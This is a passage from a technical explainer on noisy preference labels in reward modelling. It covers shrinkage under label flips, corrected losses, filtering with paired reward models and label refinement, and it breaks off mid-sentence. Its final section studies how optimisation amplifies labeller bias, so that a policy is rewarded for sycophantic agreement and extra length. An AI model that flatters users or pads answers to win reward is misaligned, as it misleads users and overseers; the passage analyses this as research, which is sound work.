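Uneven shrinkage means the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly. Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 4, 2 and 0. The noisy labels imply a gap of 0.99 between A and B and 0.99 between B and C, so A should lead C by 1.97. But the labels comparing A and C imply a gap of only 1.32, so no set of scores can match all three gaps. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by 0.79, B ahead of C by 0.79, and A ahead of C by 1.58.

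The compromise still ranks the responses correctly. This holds whenever every pair is compared equally often, because a better response then has more expected wins, and the fit ranks responses by expected wins. With sparser comparisons, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose there is also a response D with a true score of 3.5, and the dataset compares only A with C, B with C, and D with B. The labels put D 0.80 above B and B 0.99 above C, so D ends up 1.79 above C. A ends up only 1.32 above C, although A is better than D. Collecting more labels for the same three pairs would not fix this.

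Preference datasets are even sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that each response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to connect the pairs through features the responses share, and uneven shrinkage can distort those connections too.

### Two stages in a row

Suppose a labelling model is wrong on a fraction $\eta_1$ of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels departs from its verdict on a fraction $\eta_2$ of new pairs. The reward model is wrong when it follows a mistake or departs from a correct verdict. If its departures are independent of the mistakes, its error rate is

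$$\eta=\eta_1(1-\eta_2)+(1-\eta_1)\eta_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-2\eta=(1-2\eta_1)(1-2\eta_2).$$

Error rates of 20% and 25% give $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, which corresponds to a combined error rate of $(1-0.3)/2=35\%$. Adding the two rates would give 45%, which is too high because some departures in the second stage happen to correct a mistake from the first.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let $b$ be the fraction of pairs on which the labelling model is wrong and the reward model departs from it. Then, in general,

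$$\eta=\eta_1+\eta_2-2b.$$

Under independence, $b$ is $0.2\times0.25=0.05$. The error rate is 5% if the reward model disagrees with all of the labelling model's mistakes ($b=0.2$), and 45% if it repeats them all ($b=0$). A reward model that agrees with its labelling model on 75% of pairs could therefore be right on anywhere from 55% to 95% of them.

Truly random errors push the result towards the good end and errors with a recognisable cause push it towards the bad end, because the reward model can repeat errors on new pairs only if something in the responses predicts them. The students that Burns and colleagues trained fell somewhere in between.

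### Agreement with imperfect labels

Errors in the human labels also lower a labelling model's measured agreement with them. If the model is right 90% of the time and the labels 75%, with independent errors, the rate of agreement is

$$0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.70.$$

If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 80% of the time would agree with the labels on 65% of pairs, and a ten-point difference in accuracy produces a five-point difference in agreement.

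Working backwards is riskier. If $A$ is the measured agreement and $h$ the accuracy of the human labels, the model's accuracy is

$$a=\frac12+\frac{2A-1}{2(2h-1)}.$$

If a labelling model agrees with human labels 70% of the time, its implied accuracy is 100% when the human labels' own accuracy, $h$, is 70%, 90% when $h$ is 75%, and 83% when $h$ is 80%. Developers rarely know $h$ to within five points, so they can infer little about a model's absolute accuracy from its agreement rate. The rate is more useful for ranking several labelling models on the same test set.

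### What noise costs in data

Suppose a reward model has to learn from many similar pairs that people slightly prefer one kind of response, with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. Among $n$ labels, the fraction favouring that kind averages $\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\delta$, with a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For the average to be two standard errors above one half, the dataset needs

$$n\approx\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2\,\delta^2}.$$

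Flips therefore multiply the number of labels by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. For a 60% preference, $\delta$ is 0.1:

| Flip rate | Multiplier | Labels needed for a 60% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 156 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 278 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 625 |
| 35% | 11 | 1,111 |
| 40% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 45% | 100 | 10,000 |

The multiplier is larger for strong preferences because their clean labels are so consistent. At 20% flips, it is about 5.9 for a 90% preference. But strong preferences need few labels with or without flips.

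This formula gives a rough way to compare prices, though it counts only random errors. If the human annotator is right 85% of the time and the model 75%, their multipliers are 2.0 and 4.0. At the 2023 rates of 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for a model's, the equivalent of one clean label then costs about $1.37 from people and 24 cents from the model. The model remains cheaper until its flip rate reaches almost 40%.

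Soft labels reduce some of the harm from random label errors. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies graded labels, such as "slightly better", and assumes that they average to the true preference probability. Under that assumption, graded and hard labels give the same expected loss, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Graded labels vary less around the average, and the paper proves that this lowers the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. But if flips have already turned a preference probability of 0.9 into 0.74, a soft label of 0.74 removes only the sampling noise and leaves the gap at 1.05. A corrected loss is needed to undo the shrinkage. The one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by $1-2\eta$, so it is undefined when $\eta$ is one half.

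### Experiments with deliberate flips

Researchers test these predictions by randomly reversing training labels and leaving the test set unchanged. In an early experiment, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. Reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy, and the paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant". This overstates their robustness, because random guessing is already 50% accurate. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean falling to 55% and losing about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

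The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, as the shrinkage formula implies. On UltraFeedback, this shift roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the models had been overconfident before the researchers added the flips.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, a paper about filtering noisy pairs with two reward models, also report results for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model with no correction:

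| Flips added | HH-RLHF, own test set | HH-RLHF, RewardBench | UltraFeedback, own test set | UltraFeedback, RewardBench | Skywork, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 66.5% | 72.6% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 67.3% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 62.6% | 66.5% | 60.6% |

By the formula, flipping 40% of a dataset's labels leaves it with as much information about weak preferences as a clean dataset a twenty-fifth its size. How much this hurts depends on how many of the labels the model needed. On RewardBench, the model trained on Skywork lost 23 points, while the one trained on HH-RLHF lost 2. Shen and colleagues had found that, for most datasets, training on more pairs didn't improve most RewardBench scores, so losing information may not lower them much either. Skywork's labels probably contributed more to its model's score than HH-RLHF's did.

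The 0% row also contains errors, because some of the original labels were wrong. If 25% of a dataset's labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all its labels at random would bring the total to 45%. The correct share exceeds the wrong share by 0.5 before the flips, and the flips multiply that difference by 0.2, leaving $0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing a quarter of the labels is roughly equivalent to a flip rate $\eta$ of 12.5%. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with no noise, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three-quarters and 53.2% with all of them random. Most of the fall came between three-quarters and all random, where $1-2\eta$ drops from 0.25 to zero.

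A reward model's scores can change a lot while its accuracy barely drops. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped up to half of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy dropped by 0.9 points. Wu estimates that the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

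Under the shrinkage formula, a true gap of 4 is halved when about 10% of labels are flipped, a gap of 2 at about 20%, and a very small gap at 25%. The DeBERTa figure falls within this range, but the Gemma figure is higher than the formula gives for any gap. The Gemma figure may be imprecise, since it comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates with three training runs each, or Gemma may not have reached the scores that minimise the loss.

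Wu then used the noisy reward models from the DeBERTa and Gemma experiments for best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, and judged the results with a reward model trained on the original labels. Higher flip rates reduced the improvement from selection, and a 50% flip rate eliminated it. Yet every noisy model gave its chosen responses higher scores as N increased. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the maximum rises when there are more scores to choose from, so a rising reward is not evidence that the labels were good.

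Label flips that depend on the responses do much more damage than random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests the implicit reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with direct preference optimisation. The reward's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0% when 40% of labels were flipped at random, and to 51.7% when only 10% were flipped according to length.

### Is the right order enough?

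Random label flips at a rate below one half mostly preserve the order of reward scores but shrink the gaps between them, so their effect on the policy depends on whether the gaps matter. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is clearly true for best-of-N selection, which returns the same response under any set of scores with the same order. They tested the argument by replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with a classifier that learns whether a single response won its comparison. Under simulated label errors of 5–38%, the Bradley–Terry models gave better best-of-500 selection when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, while the classifiers handled higher error rates better.

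Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The training time needed for a given increase in reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. They confirmed this with an artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11. A policy trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with ordinary reward models, one of which had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Over longer training, inaccurate reward models can stop helping sooner or even make the policy worse.

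Developers can easily correct uniformly smaller gaps by rescaling the scores, as Razin and colleagues did before comparing their models. Rescaling doesn't fix the uneven shrinkage from flips. If a developer multiplies the scores so that the gap of 0.99 becomes 2 again, the gap of 1.32 becomes 2.7 instead of 4. Under the usual penalised objective with $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by $e$ to the power of their gap. A gap of 4 raises the odds of the better response by a factor of 55, and a gap of 2.7 by a factor of about 15. The policy still learns to favour the better response, but much less strongly than it should.

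The order of responses also doesn't determine how to make trade-offs between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two policies, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. People who care more about the first prompt can give exactly the same preference labels as people who care more about the second, yet the two groups want different policies. No training method that uses only the order of responses can distinguish these groups, even if the labels have no errors.

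### Why errors collect on close pairs

Two similar responses are harder for annotators and labelling models to rank than a good one and a terrible one. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each, then sorted the pairs by the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs, and those verdicts matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, nearly 40% of the votes were 9–3 or closer, and those verdicts matched the labels less than half the time. The reward model was trained on the same dataset's labels, which probably inflates the match on large gaps somewhat.

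Errors concentrated on close pairs can be less harmful to the scores than uniform flips. Suppose one response in each pair is truly better, and an annotator picks it with probability $\sigma(kd)$, where $d$ is the true score gap and $k$ measures the annotator's skill. The log-odds of the labels are then $kd$, so every gap shrinks by the same factor, the gaps still add up and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. Sun and colleagues calculate that about 67.5% of labels are correct under this assumption when the responses' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/k$. Uniform flips at the same error rate would limit every score gap to 0.73, but this annotator's errors impose no limit because they rarely occur on obvious pairs.

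The damage is concentrated in the close pairs. Suppose half of all pairs are close and half are clear, and that the two stages make independent errors within each group:

| | First-stage error | Second-stage departure | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Close pairs | 35% | 40% | 47% |
| Average | 20% | 25% | 30.5% |

The two stages still have average error rates of 20% and 25%, and their combined error rate is 30.5% instead of 35%. But the reward model is right on only 53% of close pairs. First-stage errors alone multiply the number of labels needed by 1.2 for clear pairs and 11 for close ones, so the factor of 2.8 calculated from the average rate of 20% is misleading for both.

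The overall harm that errors on close pairs do to a reward model is less certain. Wu compared reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps to reversing the 30% with the largest. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest left it largely intact. This is surprising because clear pairs differ most in quality, so reversing them should mislead the model most. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns. The result held for both DeBERTa and Gemma, but only on HH-RLHF, which has many close pairs.

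Paying people to label only the difficult pairs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes such a method, reports that wrong human labels are mixed in with the hard pairs it selects, so these errors are more likely to carry over into later rounds of training. Close pairs also become more common once the reward model scores a policy's own responses. A reward model can therefore be right on most of a benchmark's clear pairs and still give the policy scores little better than chance.

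## Filtering, softening and correcting noisy labels

A developer can still correct for errors after the labelling model has written its labels. One option is to train the reward model with a loss that allows for flipped labels. Another is to search for suspect labels and reverse, soften or drop them before training. Each method assumes something about where the errors are, and the labels give only indirect evidence of that.

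### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let $g$ be the score of the response the label favours minus the score of the other, and $\ell(g)=\log(1+e^{-g})$ the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If every label has the same known probability $\eta$ of being flipped, the corrected loss is

$$L(g)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(g)-\eta\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\eta}.$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed this correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), but it works for a reward model too. To see that it is unbiased, suppose the correct label would give a loss of $\ell(g)$. A flip reverses the sign of $g$, so the average corrected loss is

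$$(1-\eta)\,L(g)+\eta\,L(-g)=\frac{(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2}{1-2\eta}\,\ell(g)=\ell(g).$$

The terms in $\ell(-g)$ cancel, and $(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2$ equals $1-2\eta$.

Since $\ell(-g)=\ell(g)+g$, the corrected loss is also

$$L(g)=\ell(g)-\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,g,$$

which is the ordinary loss with a bonus for wide gaps. The bonus is $g/3$ at a flip rate of 20% and $2g$ at 40%. Averaged over many similar pairs, it cancels the shrinkage that flips cause. On a single pair it has no limit, so a network that can memorise individual pairs can lower the loss forever by widening each gap, including the gaps that point the wrong way.

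The developer also has to know $\eta$. If the true rate is $\eta$ and the developer assumes $\hat\eta$, the reward model settles at a preference $p$ that satisfies

$$p-\tfrac12=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-2\hat\eta}\,\big(p^*-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the true preference. For a true preference of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20%, this gives:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
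| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 1.10, which is impossible | grows without limit |

A developer who is unsure of the noise rate should guess low. Guessing too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but guessing too high is worse, because above 26% in this example no finite gap minimises the loss.

Even with the right $\eta$, the correction can't restore information that the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order $\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this gap as small as it would be without flips requires $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs, the same multiplier as for uncorrected labels.

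Zhang and colleagues adapted the correction to reward models and tested it on their datasets with added label flips. At 20% flips, it raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 70.0%. At 40%, it did not improve accuracy (62.3% against 62.8%), perhaps because the bonus is then so large that each wrong label shifts the scores too much.

They also tried label smoothing, which replaces every hard label with a soft one such as 0.9. Smoothing shrinks the fitted preferences further, the opposite of what the correction does, but it also gives every pair a finite target gap, which makes the model less likely to memorise wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 69.9%, almost the same as the correction's. This isn't surprising, since uniform flips mostly preserve the order of the scores and accuracy depends only on that order. Undoing the shrinkage might matter more in reinforcement learning.

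### Flip rates that differ from pair to pair

A single flip rate is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for every pair. If $p$ is the model's probability that the labelled winner is better, the loss is

$$L=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

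The expression in brackets is the flip-rate formula from the previous section, so this loss adjusts the model's clean preference for label flips before fitting it to the noisy labels. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5, training favours the response labelled as rejected.

The flip model is a logistic regression that predicts $\varepsilon$ from six numbers: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. Training starts with a warm-up focused on the flip model, then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy.

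Xu and colleagues prove that the loss has the same minimiser as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the preferences are correct. In practice, neither is known at the start. If 74% of labels on some kind of pair favour one response, the true preference could be 0.9 with 20% flips, 0.74 with no flips, or even 0.1 with 80% flips. All of these fit the labels equally well. The method distinguishes between them using the assumption that flips depend only on the chosen features, together with whatever the policy has already learned about good responses. At 20% flips on the HH Golden dataset, accuracy was 77–85% without the warm-up and 97–98.6% with it, as one would expect if the starting point determines which explanation training reaches.

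The features also limit which errors the method can describe. They stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the flip model can learn that labels are unreliable when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that the labels favour the longer response. If a labelling model always picks the longer response, its labels are right when that response is better and wrong otherwise, but the features can be identical in both cases.

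With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, the correction reached a reported accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. But Xu and colleagues simulated the flips with a logistic model of the same general form as the correction's, reversing a pair whenever its flip probability exceeded 0.8. Although they gave the correction only the length features in these runs to create some mismatch, its estimates still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities.

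The runs without added flips are better evidence of how the method handles real label errors. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's loss on UltraFeedback's original labels reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but both models' responses beat the starting model's in about 67% of comparisons. The paper also derives the loss for a reward model, but all of its experiments train policies directly.

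### Ten reward models vote on each label

A developer can look for labels that contradict the rest of the dataset instead of modelling the flips. In the second *Secrets of RLHF* report, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and averaged the result across the models, calling this the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that on average the models preferred the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label.

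In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength was −5.9. The strength was 0.003 for a pair of near-identical questions about a running routine.

To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. They also sorted the training data by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, but much better when the labels were reversed. Models trained on the next two tenths were right about half the time.

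They tried three repairs. One reversed the labels of the lowest tenth. Another softened every label with a negative strength. The third, an adaptive margin, asks for wider gaps on pairs with a higher strength $\hat\mu$:

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-\hat\mu).$$

(The paper prints $\hat\mu$ outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training, but its description matches this form.) The margin and the soft label together set the target reward gap. If a suspect pair has a strength of −2 and a soft label of 0.9, the target gap is $\log 9-2\approx 0.2$, so the reward model treats the pair almost as a tie.

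Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of a policy trained from the unrepaired data:

| Repair | Harmlessness: wins / ties / losses | Helpfulness: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6% | 21 / 58 / 21% |
| Reverse lowest tenth | 66 / 24 / 10% | 20 / 60 / 20% |
| Reverse lowest tenth, with margin | 59 / 35 / 6% | 28 / 56 / 16% |
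| Soften negative strengths, with margin | 69 / 24 / 7% | 24 / 60 / 16% |

Repairing the labels helped a lot with harmful requests but very little with ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the harmlessness labels contained more errors. The small leads in helpfulness could be due to chance, since they were measured on only 100 prompts.

A negative strength means that a label disagrees with what the models learned from the other labels. The label may be wrong, or the annotator may have an unusual but reasonable preference. Because all ten models are trained on the same dataset, combining them can't correct an error that most of the labels share. If annotators usually prefer evasive answers, the method will flag the few labels that favor direct ones.

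### Graded labels and ties

Annotators often know that a pair is close, but a yes-or-no label can't record that. The ordinal-feedback paper by Liu and colleagues gives an exact condition under which finer labels help. Each grade gets a number, such as 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse", and, as before, a pair's labels must average to its true preference probability. A finer set of labels then improves on a coarser one if each finer label equals the average of the coarser labels it could stand for.

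Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response. Yes-or-no labels then average 0.9 and have a variance of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. With a "same" option, the labels can still average 0.9 if 80% of annotators answer 1 and 20% answer 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.04. If annotators can also answer 0.2 or 0.8, an even split between 0.8 and 1 gives the same average with a variance of 0.01.

More grades don't always reduce label noise. If people are evenly split on a pair, the three-grade scale can give a label of 0.5 every time. A four-grade scale of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 has no middle option, so labels that average 0.5 have a variance of at least 0.09.

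The condition also depends on annotators using the grades as intended. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. If annotators use that grade for pairs where 90% would, the labels become biased, and collecting more labels won't help.

In their experiment, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and they drew labels from it at different levels of detail. They then trained small reward models, with five runs for each setting, and tested them on RewardBench:

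| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Moving from two grades to three brought most of the gain. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the Llama models were within about half a point of each other. The yes-or-no labels were drawn at random from the probabilities, so a pair with a probability of 0.9 got the wrong label one time in ten. A developer with such a model would normally apply a cut-off at one half, which adds no random flips. That developer would therefore gain less from switching to soft labels than the table shows. The labels were also unbiased by design, which may not be true of human grades.

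In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the total at 32,768 pairs and varied the share that were ties. RewardBench accuracy moved up and down with no clear trend, from 76.6% with no ties to 77.5% with three-quarters ties for Llama, and from 83.2% to 82.4% for Gemma. The cross-entropy against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities improved far more, falling from 1.04 to 0.53 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.61 for Gemma. So the ties mainly made the reward models less overconfident. Accuracy stayed about the same with only 8,192 non-tied pairs, which is notable because most preference datasets discard ties. With nothing but ties, the models did no better than chance, because giving every response the same score fits such labels perfectly.

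### Two reward models that filter for each other

Dropping labels that a reward model finds implausible is risky if the same model then trains on what remains, since it keeps the labels that confirm its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side to reduce this risk:

1. For each batch, both models score every pair.
2. Each model selects the pairs whose labels it agrees with most strongly. By default it keeps a share of $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is an estimate of the flip rate.
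3. Each model trains on the pairs that the other one selected.

Training also moves from pairs with large score gaps to pairs with small ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level. Removing either component lowered accuracy, as did having each model select its own pairs.

The paper reports an improvement of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. These are the gains over an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, in percentage points:

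| Flips added | HH-RLHF, own test set | HH-RLHF, RewardBench | UltraFeedback, own test set | UltraFeedback, RewardBench | Skywork, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

The 9.94-point gain comes from the model trained on HH-RLHF, where the gain was even larger without added flips, so it doesn't show that the method resists them. The method may be removing errors that HH-RLHF already contained, or the easy-to-hard order may suit RewardBench. The Skywork results are better evidence of resistance, because the gain rose from 2.3 points without added flips to about 9 with them.

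The filter can't remove every error, and it changes the nature of those that remain. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong at random and the other model judges 70% of pairs correctly. It agrees with a correct label 70% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time, so if the filter keeps every label it agrees with, the share of wrong labels falls from 40% to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.3}{0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3}=22\%.$$

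The filter improves the labels substantially, but every wrong label that remains is on a pair that the other model also gets wrong. Errors that were random before filtering are now systematic, so more data won't remove them. Training two models helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ, and here both learn from the same pairs.

Filtering depends less on an accurate estimate of $\eta$ than the corrected loss does. Keeping 70% to 90% of pairs gave competitive results, although keeping fewer worked better as more labels were flipped.

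### Spending a small human budget

Filters and votes can also select which pairs to send to people. *RLTHF* found that people often mislabel the pairs that the labelling model is least sure about, so it makes more sense to send pairs on which people are much more accurate than the model.

The formula for the cost of random flips gives a rough way to compare them. A label that is right with probability $a$ carries $(2a-1)^2$ times as much information about a weak preference as a clean label. With invented accuracies for three kinds of pair:

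| Kind of pair | Model's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Gain from a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar answers to a matter of taste | 60% | 65% | 0.05 |
| A fluent answer with a factual error a person can look up | 70% | 90% | 0.48 |
| A good answer and a terrible one | 95% | 97% | 0.07 |

Routing pairs to human annotators by uncertainty alone would spend the budget on matters of taste, where a human label adds a tenth as much as it does on the factual errors. To estimate label accuracy for each kind of pair, a developer could have a few hundred of each labelled by both an ordinary annotator and an expert with plenty of time. An uncertainty score also misses pairs where the model is confidently wrong, so part of the budget should go to a random sample.

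### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations instead

All these methods prepare the comparisons for training a reward model or a policy. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, argue that unreliable comparisons are more useful for improving the demonstrations, the example answers that a model learns to imitate before any preference training.

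In their main experiments, a small model stands in for an unreliable human. One copy writes the demonstrations, and another, fitted as a pairwise model, makes the comparisons. Each round of iterative label refinement has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a large model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't see, so that it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
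3. Have the pairwise model compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. At most 15% of demonstrations change per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
4. Train a fresh model on the updated set.

A wrong comparison then does limited damage, because it adds only one bad example to a large dataset. Training also restarts from the pretrained model each round, so the policy doesn't accumulate earlier errors.

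On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. These are the larger model's accuracies:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

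The corrected loss did no better than plain DPO. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the small model's errors, which follow a pattern because they come from faulty reasoning, whereas the correction assumes that labels are flipped at random. DPO was already using only the 15% of comparisons that the small model was most confident about. Using all of them lowered its accuracy after one round from 36% to 32%.

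Refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings, which included database queries, safe instruction-following and a 70-billion-parameter student. Replacing demonstrations without using the comparisons made the models worse. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons came from an oracle with access to the correct answers.

In a smaller study, people had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to make each comparison. One writer explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of woodland, and another participant replaced that answer with the model's correct one. Refinement again outperformed DPO over two rounds. But the results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when people can't judge the answers.

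The method's advantage depends on the existing demonstrations being poor. Among prompts where exactly one of the two answers is right, let $b$ be the share where the existing demonstration is right. If the pairwise model is equally accurate whichever answer is right, refinement improves the dataset only when that accuracy is above $b$. When $b$ is near one half, anything better than chance is enough. If experts wrote the demonstrations and $b$ is 0.9, a pairwise model that is right 80% of the time would make the dataset worse.

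Ye and colleagues tested only one alternative way to use comparisons, DPO. They note that training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning might give different results. They also suggest combining the approaches by doing a few rounds of refinement before preference training, but didn't test this.

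## How systematic bias passes through, and what optimisation does with it

Ye and colleagues found that the corrected loss didn't help when the labelling model's errors followed a pattern. A reward model can learn such a pattern from its labels, and optimisation then trains the policy to produce more of whatever the labelling model wrongly favours.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that moves the probability of one choice from 0.50 to 0.53 on pairs where careful people would split evenly. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the shift is hard to detect. With 100,000 labels, it is 0.16 points, and the reward model can fit 0.53 accurately. The model then learns a gap of $\log(0.53/0.47)=0.12$ between two responses that should score the same, and additional labels make the estimate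 of that gap more precise without removing it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model that is trained on unlimited data and can represent any scores. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Each pair of responses, one agreeing and one correcting, has some log-odds that the label favours the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds over such pairs is positive.

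The average of a set of log-odds can have the opposite sign from most of them. Suppose labels favour agreement with probability 0.55 on each of nine pairs and 0.05 on a tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 for the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction, even though labels are more likely to favour agreement on nine of the ten pairs.

Using many annotators gives some protection against bias that using a single labelling model does not. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a policy's implicit reward can absorb the part of a bias that all annotators share, because that part depends only on the prompt and the response. The reward can't absorb differences between annotators, because the policy isn't given the annotator's identity. When one model writes all the labels, the reward can absorb all of that model's bias.

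### A linear example

Suppose the labelling model scores a response as

$$s = q + b\,\ell,$$

where $q$ is quality, $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words and $b=0.5$. It turns score differences into soft labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model with enough data then learns $s$ up to a constant for each prompt, including the length term.

Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed across the starting policy's responses, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. If the labelling model always picked the response it scored higher, it would pick the better one 75% of the time. That is respectable for a cheap judge, and accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a perfect judge with 25% of its labels flipped at random.

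Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales. For normal distributions, this raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average length by $b\sigma_\ell^2/\beta = 2/\beta$ hundred words, where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of length. Each change adds $1/\beta$ to the reward, so half of the gain in reward comes from length. In general, length's share is

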